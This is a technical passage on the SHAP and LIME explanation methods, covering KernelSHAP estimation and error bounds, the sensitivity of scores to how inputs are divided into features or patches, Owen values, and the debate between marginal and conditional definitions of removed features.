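Lundberg and Lee state that their result holds "for a given simplified input mapping". All the properties concern f_x, which is defined only once someone has chosen the units and their off values. Suppose different off values change the outputs in the table to 0.6 with nothing on, 0.9 with only unit 1 on, and 0.6 with only unit 2 on. The output with both units on is still 0.9, because that is the original input. The Shapley values become 0.3 and 0, with a base value of 0.6. The model and input have not changed, and both this explanation and the earlier one satisfy every axiom.

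Many versions of SHAP exist for this reason. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) lists three common ways to define f_x: with a fixed baseline, a marginal average or a conditional average. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) classifies Shapley methods by how they represent an absent feature, including one that uses only background cases with particular model outputs. Each definition has its own unique solution, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one definition to another. A claim that SHAP is "the only" fair explanation is true only once the definition is fixed.

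### Turning the formula into a regression

With 30 units, the formula needs more than a billion values of f_x. Lundberg and Lee's *KernelSHAP* avoids this by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's. They worked out which settings would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The answer is a squared error, no penalty for complexity, and the weights

π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

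where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and full coalitions the formula divides by zero, and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must therefore match the model exactly at these two points, which fixes φ0 and the sum of the scores.

In the two-unit example, this means that φ0 = 0.2 and φ1 + φ2 = 0.7. The other two settings have a weight of 1/2 each. To match them exactly, the scores would have to be 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.4. The squared error is smallest when the regression splits the remaining 0.3 equally between the two scores, which again gives 0.45 and 0.25.

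While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that econometricians had already published a result equivalent to their link between Shapley values and regression. Musco and Witter credit that result to Charnes and colleagues (1988). Lundberg and Lee explain the link by noting that Shapley's formula is a difference between averages, and that the average of a set of data points is the number with the smallest squared error from them.

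The regression becomes useful when it runs on a sample of coalitions. KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel, queries the model on them and solves for all the scores at once. The main alternative is to sample random orders and average the marginal contributions, but each model output then helps to estimate at most two scores, whereas in the regression it helps to estimate all of them. Lundberg and Lee compared the approaches on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than sampling orders for the same accuracy, and LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

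### Why SHAP is not local in LIME's sense

The Shapley kernel gives each very small or very large coalition a high weight. With ten units, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014, about 70 times less. Coalitions of one or nine units make up 2% of the coalitions KernelSHAP can draw, but 39% of its draws.

This is because Shapley's formula gives every position in the order an equal share. With ten units, a unit comes on first in a tenth of all orders, and the only comparison in that position is between nothing and the unit alone. The unit also comes on fifth in a tenth of all orders, but 126 different sets of four units could precede it, so that tenth is divided among 126 comparisons.

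SHAP's kernel is also symmetric, so it gives a photograph with only one patch left the same weight as one with a single patch missing, whereas LIME's kernel gives the first far less weight. SHAP accounts for the entire difference between the base value and the prediction, not only the model's behaviour near the explained input.

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the consequence with a two-feature model whose output is 2x2² if x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. With x2 fixed at 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x1 passes zero, so a user might expect x1 to matter most near zero. But if the features follow independent standard normal distributions, SHAP's score for x1 in cases where x2 = 2 is 3.75 for every positive x1 and −3.75 for every negative one. A case at x1 = 0.01, which a tiny change would push over the boundary,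 gets the same score as a case at x1 = 3. The tabular version of LIME also gave x1 a constant score on each side of zero.

Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives more weight to replacement values close to the explained case. The score for x1 then shrinks as the case moves away from the boundary. A neighbourhood score can also have the opposite sign from the ordinary SHAP score. If a case lies in a dip of the model's output that is still above the overall average, SHAP's score is positive because the output is above average, while the neighbourhood score is negative because the output is lower than at nearby points. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that their version also satisfies all the Shapley axioms, since it changes only f_x. However, the user has to choose the size of the neighbourhood. With a very large neighbourhood, the scores approach those of ordinary SHAP. Shrinking the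 neighbourhood eventually brings the scores to zero and makes the estimates noisier where data is sparse.

### The cost of an estimate

According to the SHAP package's documentation, KernelSHAP by default evaluates 2M + 2,048 settings for each prediction. That is enough to cover every coalition when there are up to 11 units, but only about two in a million when there are 30. Each setting requires one model output per row of background data, the sample from which the package takes its replacement values. With 100 background rows, explaining one prediction from a 30-column table takes about 210,000 model outputs. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling above that. Faster exact methods exist for some types of model, such as decision trees.

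The default limit on features matters more than the default number of samples. Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP package has kept only ten features per explanation unless the user changes the setting. In a table with 30 columns, at least 20 therefore get a score of zero, even if the model uses them. If 12 columns contributed equally, Shapley's formula would give them equal scores, but under this default at least two would get zero, which violates the symmetry axiom. The scores still add up to the right total, so checking the sum would not reveal the omission.

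In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) measured the sampling error by explaining one prediction about a person's income 250 times. Nearly all of the error was variance, the scatter between runs, rather than bias, a consistent deviation in one direction. They also built a version that is provably unbiased, but its results scattered more, and they recommend the original. The unbiased version's variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and the original appears to behave the same way, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many model evaluations.

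A single run of standard KernelSHAP does not show how far off its scores might be. Covert and Lee showed how to estimate the uncertainty during a run and stop once it is small enough. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes upper and lower bounds that provably contain the exact score. This takes much longer than one run of KernelSHAP. But on the three tables used for the comparison, KernelSHAP could not match Verified SHAP's accuracy within the available memory, and repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure how much its scores vary took between two and six minutes.

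### Better estimators

Covert and Lee proposed a simple improvement to KernelSHAP called *paired sampling*. Whenever the method draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, in which every switch is reversed. Musco and Witter found that this reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried.

Researchers took several years to explain why pairing works so well. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired KernelSHAP gives exact scores when units interact only in pairs, if the sample is varied enough. *PolySHAP* then showed that, for any model, pairing gives the same scores as fitting a more complex surrogate with a term for every pair of units. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) gave the general explanation in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They proved that Shapley values depend only on the differences between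 each coalition's output and its complement's. Pairing removes everything else from the regression. In the two-unit table, the differences are 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The first is the sum of the two scores and the second is the gap between them, so the scores are 0.45 and 0.25.

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP draws coalitions differently from KernelSHAP. It picks a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size, so it draws very small and very large coalitions less often. It corrects for this in the regression and still estimates the exact Shapley values. On a crime dataset with 101 columns and ten samples per column, the average squared error was 11.8% of the squared scores for basic KernelSHAP, 2.3% for the SHAP package's optimised version and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that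 of the optimised version.

Leverage SHAP also comes with a guarantee. With n units, a number of samples on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) is enough for the following bound to hold with probability 1 − δ:

‖φ − φ̃‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖²

Here φ is the list of exact scores, φ̃ is the estimate, and ε sets the desired precision. γ measures how badly even the best weighted sum of switches fits the model's outputs. The bound is therefore weaker for models whose units interact strongly. Musco and Witter found that the actual errors also grew with γ for all the regression-based methods they tested.

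Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved the first comparable guarantee for KernelSHAP in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. In their analysis, KernelSHAP's way of drawing coalitions is at worst slightly less efficient than Leverage SHAP's and for some models much more efficient, so neither is best for every model. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) calculates how many samples are enough for the ordinary sampling variance to dominate the error. With n units, this number grows like n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP. These results describe how the number of samples grows with the number of units, but not how many samples to take for a particular table.

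Newer estimators fit a more flexible model to the sampled outputs and then compute that model's Shapley values. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose, uses boosted trees to find the most important interactions and then fits only the terms that can affect the scores. With about 100 samples per unit, its average rank across eight test cases was 1.5, the best of 11 estimators, while Leverage SHAP's was 3.25. On the crime data, its squared error was about a sixth of Leverage SHAP's. This advantage depends on having enough samples to detect interactions. With fewer than ten per unit, OddSHAP returns the scores of its boosted trees. A rival design that ignores all interactions among five or more units was more accurate on most of the tree models but much less accurate on the two neural networks, where such interactions matter.

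### Errors that more samples cannot remove

All of these tests measure how far an estimate is from the exact Shapley values of a chosen f_x. In the tests of OddSHAP on tables, 50 background rows define f_x, and the "true" scores are the exact ones for those 50 rows. Chen and colleagues note that their methods work for any definition of f_x, so the choice does not matter for their purposes. It does matter to someone reading the explanation, because a perfect estimator removes only the error from sampling coalitions. Using more background rows reduces the sampling error in the averages that make up f_x, but neither corrects unsuitable off values. Sarpong and Commey point out that default KernelSHAP draws the missing features independently of the ones it keeps, and that its scores depend on this independence assumption however precisely it computes them.

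When two SHAP programs disagree, the two kinds of error are easy to confuse because the programs may differ in both their definitions and their estimators. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* separates the two errors by using the same estimation procedure for every definition, so the remaining differences come from the definitions.

Condensing the outputs into one number per unit also loses information that no estimator can restore. The two-unit example has no sampling error, since its scores use all four outputs. Suppose the model's output were 0.8 instead of 0.5 with only unit 1 on, and 0.6 instead of 0.3 with only unit 2 on. The units would then partly duplicate each other, rather than reinforce each other as they do in the original table, but their exact scores would still be 0.45 and 0.25.

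## Does it matter how the input is divided into parts?

Dividing an input differently can change its scores even if the model, the case and the off values stay the same. Suppose a model outputs 1 when the whole input is present and 0 when any part of it is missing. If the input has two units, whichever is turned on last raises the output from 0 to 1. Each unit comes last in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the second unit is then split in two, each of the three units comes last in a third of the orders and scores 1/3. The two parts of the old second unit now score 2/3 in total, compared with 1/2 before the split.

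LIME's scores shift in a similar way. With a very wide kernel, its formula for image patches gives each of two patches a score of 1/2. Splitting the second patch in two changes the scores to 1/4 for each of the three patches. The two parts of the second patch still total 1/2, but the first patch's score falls to 1/4, so the content of the second patch again accounts for two thirds of the total.

The split would make no difference if the model just added up the effects of its units. If the two halves always added 0.3 and 0.2 to the output, their scores would sum to 0.5, the same as the undivided unit's score. The effect of splitting therefore depends on how strongly the units interact, and researchers have measured it for tables, images and time series.

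### Binning age and merging categories of race

Analysts often decide what each unit of a table contains while preparing the data, before anyone runs an explainer. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested two routine steps, binning ages and merging categories of race. They used eight features from 2018 US census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For each way of representing age or race, they trained a new gradient-boosting model and compared its SHAP scores with those of a model trained on the original data.

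The average score for age rose with the number of bins. With five or ten bins, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking for some people. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The table has only eight features, so a move of 20 places implies that the ranking separately counted the many columns created by splitting the categorical features.

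For race, they compared the original four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) with versions that kept one category and merged the rest. The average score for race fell in every merged version. When the only categories were Asian and everyone else, far fewer people had race as their most important feature, but for the few who still did, its average score was higher than with the original categories.

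These experiments changed the model as well as the explanation. A model that receives only broad age bands has less information about age, so part of the fall in the scores may reflect a real change in how the model uses age. Hwang and colleagues also give an example in which the model stayed fixed. They explained one person's prediction before and after replacing each age with the median of its bin, using 12 bins of equal width. The score for age shrank from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth. They suggest that this happens when an exact age is unusual in the data but its age band is common. This one case shows that the effect can occur, but doesn't establish how common it is.

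### Separating the effect from noise

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested 120 cases with a fixed random forest of 200 trees that predicts from 12 columns of US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the forest, using three, five or ten bins that had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people (quantile bins). With three equal-width bins, for example, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.2.

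Because KernelSHAP's and LIME's scores vary from run to run, Patel ran each method several times on the original ages and measured noise as the typical change between runs. Patel also turned off LIME's own quartile binning, which would otherwise have applied in every condition. The table gives the median change in the age score as a multiple of the same method's noise.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME | Cases whose predicted class changed |
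|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, quantile | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, quantile | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, quantile | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

After binning, SHAP's age score changed by more than its noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two. One of those two is marginal, because the change falls just below the noise when scores are expressed as shares of each explanation's total. Binning may still have affected LIME's score in the other four conditions. Patel used the same random samples before and after binning but different ones to measure noise, so an effect can be real and still be smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs. A user who compared one LIME explanation from before binning with one from after could not tell such an effect from noise.

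The order of the features barely changed. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features were typically the same. Binning would therefore matter little to someone who only wants a shortlist of features, but more to someone who uses the size of a score to judge how much age mattered. The usual checks on a model would not have revealed the change in scores. The forest's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks high earners above others, fell from 0.914 to no lower than 0.910. Yet depending on the bins, between 45% and 94% of cases kept the same predicted class while their SHAP score for age changed by more than the 95th percentile of the noise.

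### Why the experiment cannot isolate the explainer

Patel also proved that, for KernelSHAP, binning the ages in this way is equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a different person. KernelSHAP builds each test row by taking some columns from the explained case and the rest from a background row. Suppose the case is 38 years old and the background person is 60. The age in every test row is then either 38 or 60, which three equal-width bins round to 29.2 or 53.5. Rounding the two ages first and combining the rows afterwards produces exactly the same rows. If q is the rounding rule, x the case, b the background row and S the set of columns taken from the case, then

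q(splice(x, b, S)) = splice(q(x), q(b), S)

The forest receives the same rows either way, so it produces the same scores. Patel checked this on 12 cases, and the scores matched exactly in all of them.

A change in the age score could therefore come from the new representation of age, or from the forest responding differently to someone aged 29.2 than to someone aged 38. No experiment of this type with a fixed model can separate the two. The number of switches also stays at 12, so the results concern how precisely a unit records its content, not the effect of splitting or merging units.

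The equivalence does not hold for LIME, which draws its samples from the original ages and fits a straight line to outputs that now change in steps. LIME's scores may have moved less because the line averages out these steps. Another possible reason is that SHAP's scores must add up to the prediction minus the base value, so any change in the prediction has to appear in the scores, whereas in LIME it can appear in the intercept. LIME's greater noise may also hide part of the effect. Patel could not determine which explanation is right, and tested only one feature, one dataset and one type of model.

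### One column or fifteen

Many models cannot process categories such as occupations directly, so *one-hot encoding* replaces a categorical column with one column per category, each containing 0 or 1. In Patel's table this turns 12 columns into 106, and an explanation would give occupation alone 15 scores. Hwang and colleagues describe how such scores can be redundant. If a model predicts a low risk of lung cancer for a non-smoker, the explanation might attribute the prediction both to "smoker = no" being 1 and to "smoker = yes" being 0.

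Separate switches also let LIME generate impossible rows, with two occupations or none. Patel avoided this by giving the explainers one switch per original column and doing the encoding inside the model. Hwang and colleagues left the encoded columns separate and added up the scores for race afterwards. As the opening example shows, the two approaches can give different totals.

### Patches of an image

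SLIC is a common alternative to Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm for dividing images into patches. Both group pixels by colour and position, but SLIC lets the user set the approximate number of patches.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs and three neural networks. They hid pixels in order from highest-scoring to lowest-scoring, then in the reverse order, and measured quality as the difference between the network's average outputs in the two tests. Replacing a 7 × 7 grid with about 49 SLIC patches raised this measure from 15.0% to 17.4% for LIME and from 14.6% to 17.5% for SHAP. With either set of patches, switching between LIME and SHAP changed it by at most 0.4 points. The choice of samples mattered more. With the largest samples, LIME averaged 25.8% when each patch had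 an even chance of being hidden, and 18.2% when most samples hid either very few patches or nearly all of them.

*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the choice of patch algorithm had minimal effect. However, its method averages a network's gradients over each patch instead of hiding patches, so a poorly drawn patch cannot produce a misleading altered image.

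Scanned documents are harder to divide than photographs, because algorithms that group pixels by colour tend to break up blocks of text. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of dividing scanned invoices, budgets and forms for LIME. Some of these methods used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. The table gives six of the nine. "Agreement" is the average rank correlation between repeated runs. Insertion uncovers the units from the highest score down, so a high value is better. Deletion covers them in the same order, so a low value is better.

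| Units | Agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift patches | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC patches | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one unit for the rest of the page | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid for the rest | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

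Much of the difference in stability comes from the number of units. LIME estimates one coefficient per unit, so with the same number of samples, its estimates are noisier when there are more units. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the explanations less stable than SLIC's. The content of the units also matters. Adding a single unit for the rest of the page left R² almost unchanged but lowered the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. Neither SLIC nor a grid is best for every type of image. The 4 × 4 grid did better than SLIC on three of the four measures here, but SLIC did better than a grid on photographs. As in the GLIME comparison, R² is hard to compare between rows because each division produces its own samples.

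Even sensible patches can give the model overlapping information. In Sokol and Flach's example, a photograph of a dog, LIME gave the two most important patches, which are next to each other, scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the network gave the correct breed a probability of 77%. Uncovering the second raised that by only 4 percentage points.

### Hand-drawn and learned patches

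Another approach is to choose patches that match what people see. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, explained 85 correct detections of malaria in images of blood cells. They measured the overlap between LIME's top patch and the area a person had marked as relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.52 for default Quickshift, 0.89 for a tuned version and 0.98 for an algorithm called Compact-Watershed. But they had tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap, which measures agreement with a person's judgement. If the network relied on a stain elsewhere in the image, a correct LIME explanation would score badly.

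LIMEcraft, a tool by Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), lets users draw the patches themselves. In a test on ten images of handwritten digits, high levels of added noise changed LIMEcraft's explanations less than LIME's. This is partly because the hand-drawn outline of the digit stayed fixed, while LIME drew new patches on each noisy image. In a study with 20 participants, LIMEcraft received higher ratings than LIME on every question, although participants were divided on whether they would use it in future. Hryniewska and colleagues warn that people will not mark a lesion they have overlooked. Hand-drawn patches can therefore make it harder to find unexpected reasons for a prediction, which explanations are supposed to reveal.

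*Beyond Pixels* (2024) divides the image with Segment Anything, a neural network trained to outline objects, instead of relying on a person. It arranges the outlines in a hierarchy from whole objects to their parts. LIME then fits its surrogate to these outlines as it would to any other patches. The outlines show what the segmentation network treats as an object, which may not be what the explained model uses.

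### Segments of a time series

A recording of a heartbeat or a star's brightness can contain thousands of time points, too many to give each its own switch. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of dividing such data into segments, using five datasets and four types of model. Most of the methods cut the series where the data changes, but cutting it into equal lengths usually worked as well or better. They concluded that the number of segments matters more than the method of choosing them.

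Segments of unequal length also cause a problem when a user wants scores for individual time points. If a segment of 100 points has a score of 0.5, copying that score to each point gives a total of 50. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide the score by the segment's length, so each point gets 0.005 and the total remains 0.5. This improved the results in most of their tests, especially for methods that produced very uneven segments. It made practically no difference with segments of equal length, since dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. The division assumes that every point in a segment contributed equally, which SHAP has not measured.

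Dividing the input into segments that make sense to people can make explanations somewhat less accurate. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) compares three ways of dividing records of business processes, which are sequences of events such as the steps in handling an application. SHAP was somewhat less accurate at identifying which events affected the prediction when it scored meaningful groups of events instead of single events.

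If a series has several variables, a unit can also combine related variables over a stretch of time. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) uses such units and had the best results in its tests on four real datasets and on artificial data with known patterns. The paper cautions that the artificial patterns were built from the same type of unit, which may have favoured its method. For text, a unit can likewise be a token, a word or a sentence.

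### Grouping columns before computing scores

If a division is too fine, the analyst can combine units and treat each group as a single unit. In the opening example, giving both halves of the second unit a single switch restores the scores of 1/2 and 1/2. Adding the halves' separate scores would still give the second unit 2/3.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the two calculations give the same result if the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group's columns and the groups are statistically independent. They note that real data rarely meets these conditions. In their simulations with linear models, the gap between the two calculations grew as the columns became more strongly correlated.

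Grouping also reduces computation. With 50 columns, Shapley's formula needs 2^49 comparisons for each score, but with five groups it needs only 16. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping columns that have similar meanings or are strongly correlated. They say there is "no gold standard" and that it may help to compute several explanations with different groups. They also recommend grouping one-hot columns that come from the same original column, where the right group is obvious.

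Grouping columns makes the explanation less detailed. In one example, researchers took a model that predicts car insurance claims and sorted its 23 columns into three groups: personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother of four who drove 27 miles to work, personal information raised the predicted probability of a claim the most. The researchers consider this unsurprising because she has a long commute and two of her children drive. But the group contains 13 columns, including income, gender and education, and its score does not show which of them mattered.

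### Owen values

*Owen values*, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, keep the detail by sharing the output in two steps, first among groups and then among the units within each group. They average over only those orders in which the members of a group come on one after another. Call the first unit in the opening example A, and the two halves of the second B1 and B2. If B1 and B2 form a group, four of the six orders remain:

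- A, B1, B2
- A, B2, B1
- B1, B2, A
- B2, B1, A

A comes last in two of the four orderings, so it scores 1/2, and B1 and B2 score 1/4 each. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the Owen values within a group always add up to the group's own Shapley value, so the analyst can divide a group further without changing its total.

However, the scores depend on the grouping. If the analyst groups A with B1 instead, B2 scores 1/2 and the other two score 1/4 each.

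| Method | Score of A | Total for B1 and B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, B as one unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, B split in two | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owen values, B1 grouped with B2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen values, A grouped with B1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The second grouping looks unreasonable here because the example states which parts belong together. In an image, an algorithm has to infer the groups. The SHAP package includes an explainer for images that repeatedly splits the picture into smaller regions and computes Owen values at each level. *ShapBPT* (2026) explains that this method evaluates only coalitions that keep regions in other branches of the hierarchy whole, so it needs fewer model outputs. *ShapBPT* bases the splits on the content of the picture. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue that the usefulness of Owen values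 depends critically on the groups. They show that hierarchies based on straight cuts or SLIC patches can violate consistency properties, and they propose a different way to build the hierarchy.

### Does a different division answer a different question?

One defence of LIME and SHAP is that explanations in different units answer different questions, so they can differ without contradicting each other. Telnoff and colleagues write that a new segmentation "changes the explanation problem itself". The opening example fits this view, since dividing an output between two participants is a different task from dividing it among three. Patel's proof also supports it, because SHAP's score for a rounded age is exactly its score for another person. Patel therefore does not take the larger changes in SHAP's scores as evidence that it is less trustworthy. Whether these changes are good or bad depends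 on what the user thinks the explanation is about.

But the defence does not cover every difference. In the tests on documents, repeated runs with the same Quickshift patches had an average rank correlation of only 0.43. The question was the same in each run, so the disagreement was noise. The defence also does little for a reader who sees "age" on two charts, one based on exact ages and the other on broad bands, and does not know that the question differs between them.

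It also leaves open whether some units are better than others for answering a user's question. Many of the documents in Telnoff and colleagues' dataset carry an identification code that reveals their category, and earlier researchers had found that hiding these codes substantially reduced classifiers' accuracy. A user might therefore want to know whether the classifier relies on the code. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC patches, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39.

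Both rankings may be accurate for their own units, since a SLIC patch can combine part of the code with the blank paper around it. But a user looking for the shortcut would probably find it with text boxes and miss it with SLIC, so text boxes are the better choice for this question. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents in which text boxes had ranked the code first, so it does not show how often SLIC would find a code that text boxes miss. A more direct test would be to cover only the code in each document and query the classifier again.

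## What should the model see when a part is removed?

Most models cannot process an input with a piece missing, so anyone using LIME or SHAP must choose what replaces each part that is switched off. For example, a white box, a grey box or a different code would each hide an identification code on a scanned form, but the classifier may respond differently to each. According to Sarpong and Commey, this is often the most consequential choice in an explanation based on Shapley values. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about the right replacement for tabular data.

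### Three ways to fill a gap in a table

As before, f_x(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are on. Write x_S for the values that stay, and R for the features that someone has removed. The three main definitions are:

- *Fixed baseline*: f_x(S) = f(x_S, b_R). The removed features take their values from one reference input, b.
- *Marginal*: f_x(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. They take their values from a random row X of the data, whatever the kept values are, and the outputs are averaged over many such rows.
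- *Conditional*: f_x(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only rows that agree with the case on the kept features.

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

Suppose a loan applicant is 22, and the feature to remove is years in the current job. A fixed baseline might replace the applicant's value with six years. The marginal version draws a value from all applicants, so some of its test rows describe a 22-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. The conditional version draws a value only from other 22-year-olds.

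A fixed baseline lets the user choose what the input is compared with. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests giving the baseline the same age as the applicant, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. If no single baseline stands out, the user can average the scores over many. When the baselines are rows of data, this average is the marginal version. The marginal and conditional versions are identical when the features are statistically independent, but real features rarely are.

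Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula but did not compute it directly. They simplified it by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal formula. A further assumption, that the model is linear, lets the user replace each removed feature with its average. KernelSHAP relies on the first assumption and averages over K background rows:

f_x(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ f(x_S, x_R^k)

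*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists KernelSHAP as a method that is defined conditionally but calculated marginally. The dispute is largely about whether the calculation or the definition is wrong.

### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with two binary features, x1 and x2. Both are 0 in half of the data and both are 1 in the other half. The model outputs x1 and ignores x2. For the case (1, 1), the two versions produce these values of f_x:

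| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in the third row. The marginal version draws x1 at random, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional version uses only data rows with x2 = 1, where x1 is also 1, so the average output is 1. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0) for the marginal version and (0.25, 0.25) for the conditional one. The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to x2, which the model ignores.

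If we change the model to add 10 whenever x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, its output stays the same on all real data, because this combination never occurs. But when the marginal version keeps x1 = 1 and draws x2 at random, half of its test rows contain this combination. The output with only x1 kept rises from 1 to 6, the average of 1 and 11. The table shows how this affects the scores, with a fixed baseline of (0, 0) for comparison.

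| Off values | Scores for f = x1 | Scores after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (6, −5) |
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (3, −2.5) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

A score of −2.5 for x2 has some basis in the model's behavior, because setting x2 to 0 in this case raises the output from 1 to 11. But no real case looks like that, so the model could not have learned from its training data how to handle one.

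### The argument for the marginal version

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal formula is correct in its own right, and that better estimates of the conditional one would make SHAP worse. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Real characteristics influence each other, but entering a different debt leaves the entered income as it was. An explanation of the model should therefore describe what happens when someone sets some of the entered numbers and leaves the rest alone. In the notation of causal inference, where do(...) means setting a value instead of observing it:

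E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Y is the model's output, and the right-hand side is the marginal formula. Using it requires no knowledge of how income, debt and age affect each other in the world, because the only causal assumption needed is that a model's inputs determine its output.

The score of 0.25 for an ignored feature is consistent with Shapley's theory, which gives zero to a participant who never makes a difference. Janzing and colleagues explain that this rule applies to f_x, not to f. In the conditional column of the first table, switching on x2 alone raises f_x from 0.5 to 1, so x2 makes a difference to f_x even though f ignores it.

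Sundararajan and Najmi examined which properties fail when applied to the model itself. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten columns, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

In another of their examples, increasing a feature's value raises the output but lowers the feature's score. The model is f = 100x + y, and the data has three equally common rows: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional score for y is 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so someone who learns that y is 0 can infer that the output includes the 100.

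Their claim that conditional scores are not linear is weaker. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. Their counterexample adds y² and x, but explains each term using only the column that appears in it. If all three explanations include both columns, each column scores 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for the sum, so linearity holds.

The conditional version is also hard to estimate. If every value in a row is unique in its column, as incomes recorded to the penny often are, then keeping any one column leaves the case itself as the only matching row. Whichever column is added first gets the prediction's whole difference from the average, so all the columns get equal scores whatever the model does. Averaging over similar rows prevents this, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no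 clear way to set that threshold.

### The argument for the conditional version

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that f_x(S) should be close to the prediction someone would expect if they knew only the features in S. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, so drawing the other features independently discards relevant information. They warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong when features are strongly related, even for a linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to estimate the conditional distributions and released the method as an R package, *shapr*.

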